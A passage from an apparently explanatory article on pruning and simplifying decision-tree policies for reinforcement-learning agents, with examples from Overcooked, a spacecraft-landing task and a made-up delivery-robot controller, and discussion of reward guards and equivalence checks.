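After the first test, `pot_ready` must be above 0.5 on the upper branch. The test against 0.2 is therefore always true, and the method removes it together with its first "wait". On the lower branch, `holding_onion` can't be more than 1, so the test against 1.4 is always false. One test remains:

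```
if pot_ready > 0.5: get a dish
else: get an onion
```

The pruning method visits each node once, so it is fast even for large trees, and it doesn't change the policy's actions as long as the starting bounds are right. In tests by Paleja and colleagues, larger trees reached higher rewards than smaller ones, so they trained a large tree and then pruned it to make it easier for people to read.

The method checks each feature separately, so it can miss impossible combinations of values. A cook in Overcooked can hold only one item, but the bounds alone would not rule out a branch for a cook holding both an onion and a dish. Still, with suitable bounds for the cup and the ball, the same idea would have found all three useless conditions in Bosio and Mueller's program.

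Pruning clearly improves readability when tree size is the proxy, since it shrank one of the Overcooked trees from 256 leaves to two. Nobody in the experiment saw an unpruned tree, so it can't show how much pruning helped people.

### Pruning branches that the agent rarely uses

Ringer and Tokic go further and remove branches that the agent can reach but rarely does. Their method runs the policy, counts visits to each node, and removes a batch of the least visited ones. If both branches of a test now lead to the same action, it replaces the test with that action. It then runs the smaller tree to measure its reward.

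A guard decides whether to keep the change. The new tree must earn at least

min(max(previous reward − Δ, floor), ceiling)

where Δ is the largest drop allowed in one step, the floor is the lowest reward the designer will ever accept, and the ceiling is the original reward minus Δ. Suppose the original tree earns 236.5, Δ is 5% of that, or 11.8, and the floor is 80%, or 189.2. The ceiling is then 224.7. If the last tree earned 215, the next one must earn at least 203.2. If the last tree earned 195, the floor applies, and the next must earn 189.2. If the last tree happened to earn 260, the next needs only 224.7, so one lucky score can't block further pruning. When a batch fails, the method splits it in half and tries again, which lets it find the nodes that the policy really needs.

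These are some of the results for the continuous version of the spacecraft-landing task:

| Leaves | Average reward | Variation (±) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 95.5 |
| 654 | 219.0 | 125.5 |
| 126 | 163.5 | 149.8 |
| 121 | 136.8 | 157.8 |
| 33 | 194.1 | 119.0 |
| 32 | 206.4 | 91.0 |
| 31 | 168.2 | 157.2 |

The tree with 32 leaves may be a good compromise between size and score, since it reached the 200 points that count as solving the task. Its result may be partly luck, though, because the trees with 31 and 33 leaves both scored below 200. If the variation is the standard deviation between episodes, each tree would need about 77 episodes for the 30-point gap between the largest tree and the 32-leaf tree to exceed two standard errors. A designer who picks the best tree from such a list should test it again on new episodes.

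The dip in the middle could also be partly chance, or the later steps may have removed harmful branches. The dip suggests the guard was loose. If the table contains the scores the guard used, the fall from 206.4 to 168.2 means the guard allowed a one-step drop of at least 16% of the original reward and had a floor no higher than 58%.

Rarely used branches may also be the ones that matter in an emergency. Suppose a branch prevents a crash that would otherwise happen once in 1,000 episodes and carry a 300-point penalty. Deleting it would lower the average reward by only 0.3, far too little for the guard to detect. Unlike contextual pruning, this method changes what the policy does, so someone has to check the states where its actions change for safety as well as reward.

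Ringer and Tokic measure readability only by the number of leaves. They also record each accepted change and its effect on reward, and argue that this record makes the simplification process easier to inspect. It could help an engineer find out when a branch disappeared.

### Cleaning up a short controller

The following made-up controller drives a delivery robot. One sensor measures the distance to the nearest obstacle in whole metres, and another measures the robot's speed in steps of 0.1 metres per second.

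```
if gap < 9.73:
    if gap < 14.2:
        if speed > 4.183: brake
        else: coast
    else: accelerate
else:
    if speed > 11.962: coast
    else:
        if speed > 12.5: brake
        else: accelerate
```

Two of the five tests are redundant, because a gap below 9.73 is always below 14.2 and a speed of 11.962 or less is never above 12.5. Removing them does not change the policy's actions.

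The next step is to simplify the constants. The gap is a whole number, so "below 9.73" and "below 10" mean the same thing. The first reading above 4.183 is 4.2, so that test becomes "at least 4.2", and the last test becomes "at least 12". Rounding 4.183 to 4.2 but keeping "above" would have changed the action at exactly 4.2.

With names for the three conditions, the controller becomes:

```
near      = gap < 10
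fast      = speed >= 4.2
top_speed = speed >= 12

if near and fast: brake
else if near or top_speed: coast
else: accelerate
```

If the gap sensor goes up to 50 metres and the speed sensor to 15 metres per second, there are 51 × 151 = 7,701 possible pairs of readings. A computer can run both versions on all of them in a moment, and if the actions always match, the behaviour is the same. With more inputs, there may be too many combinations to check one by one, but a solver can search for any state in which the two versions differ. The solver's constraints must include the sensors' step sizes, or it will report differences at gaps such as 9.8 metres, which the sensor never produces.

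A designer might prefer to round 4.2 to 4. This would make the robot brake instead of coast in the 20 of 7,701 cases where the speed is 4.0 or 4.1 and the gap is below 10. Because this changes the policy, the designer should run both versions from the same starting positions and compare whole episodes, including the worst ones.

None of these checks covers the names. If someone swapped the names "near" and "fast" throughout the program, the robot would act the same way, but readers would misunderstand the program. To test the names, the designer has to give the program to people who haven't seen the original and ask them what the robot will do.
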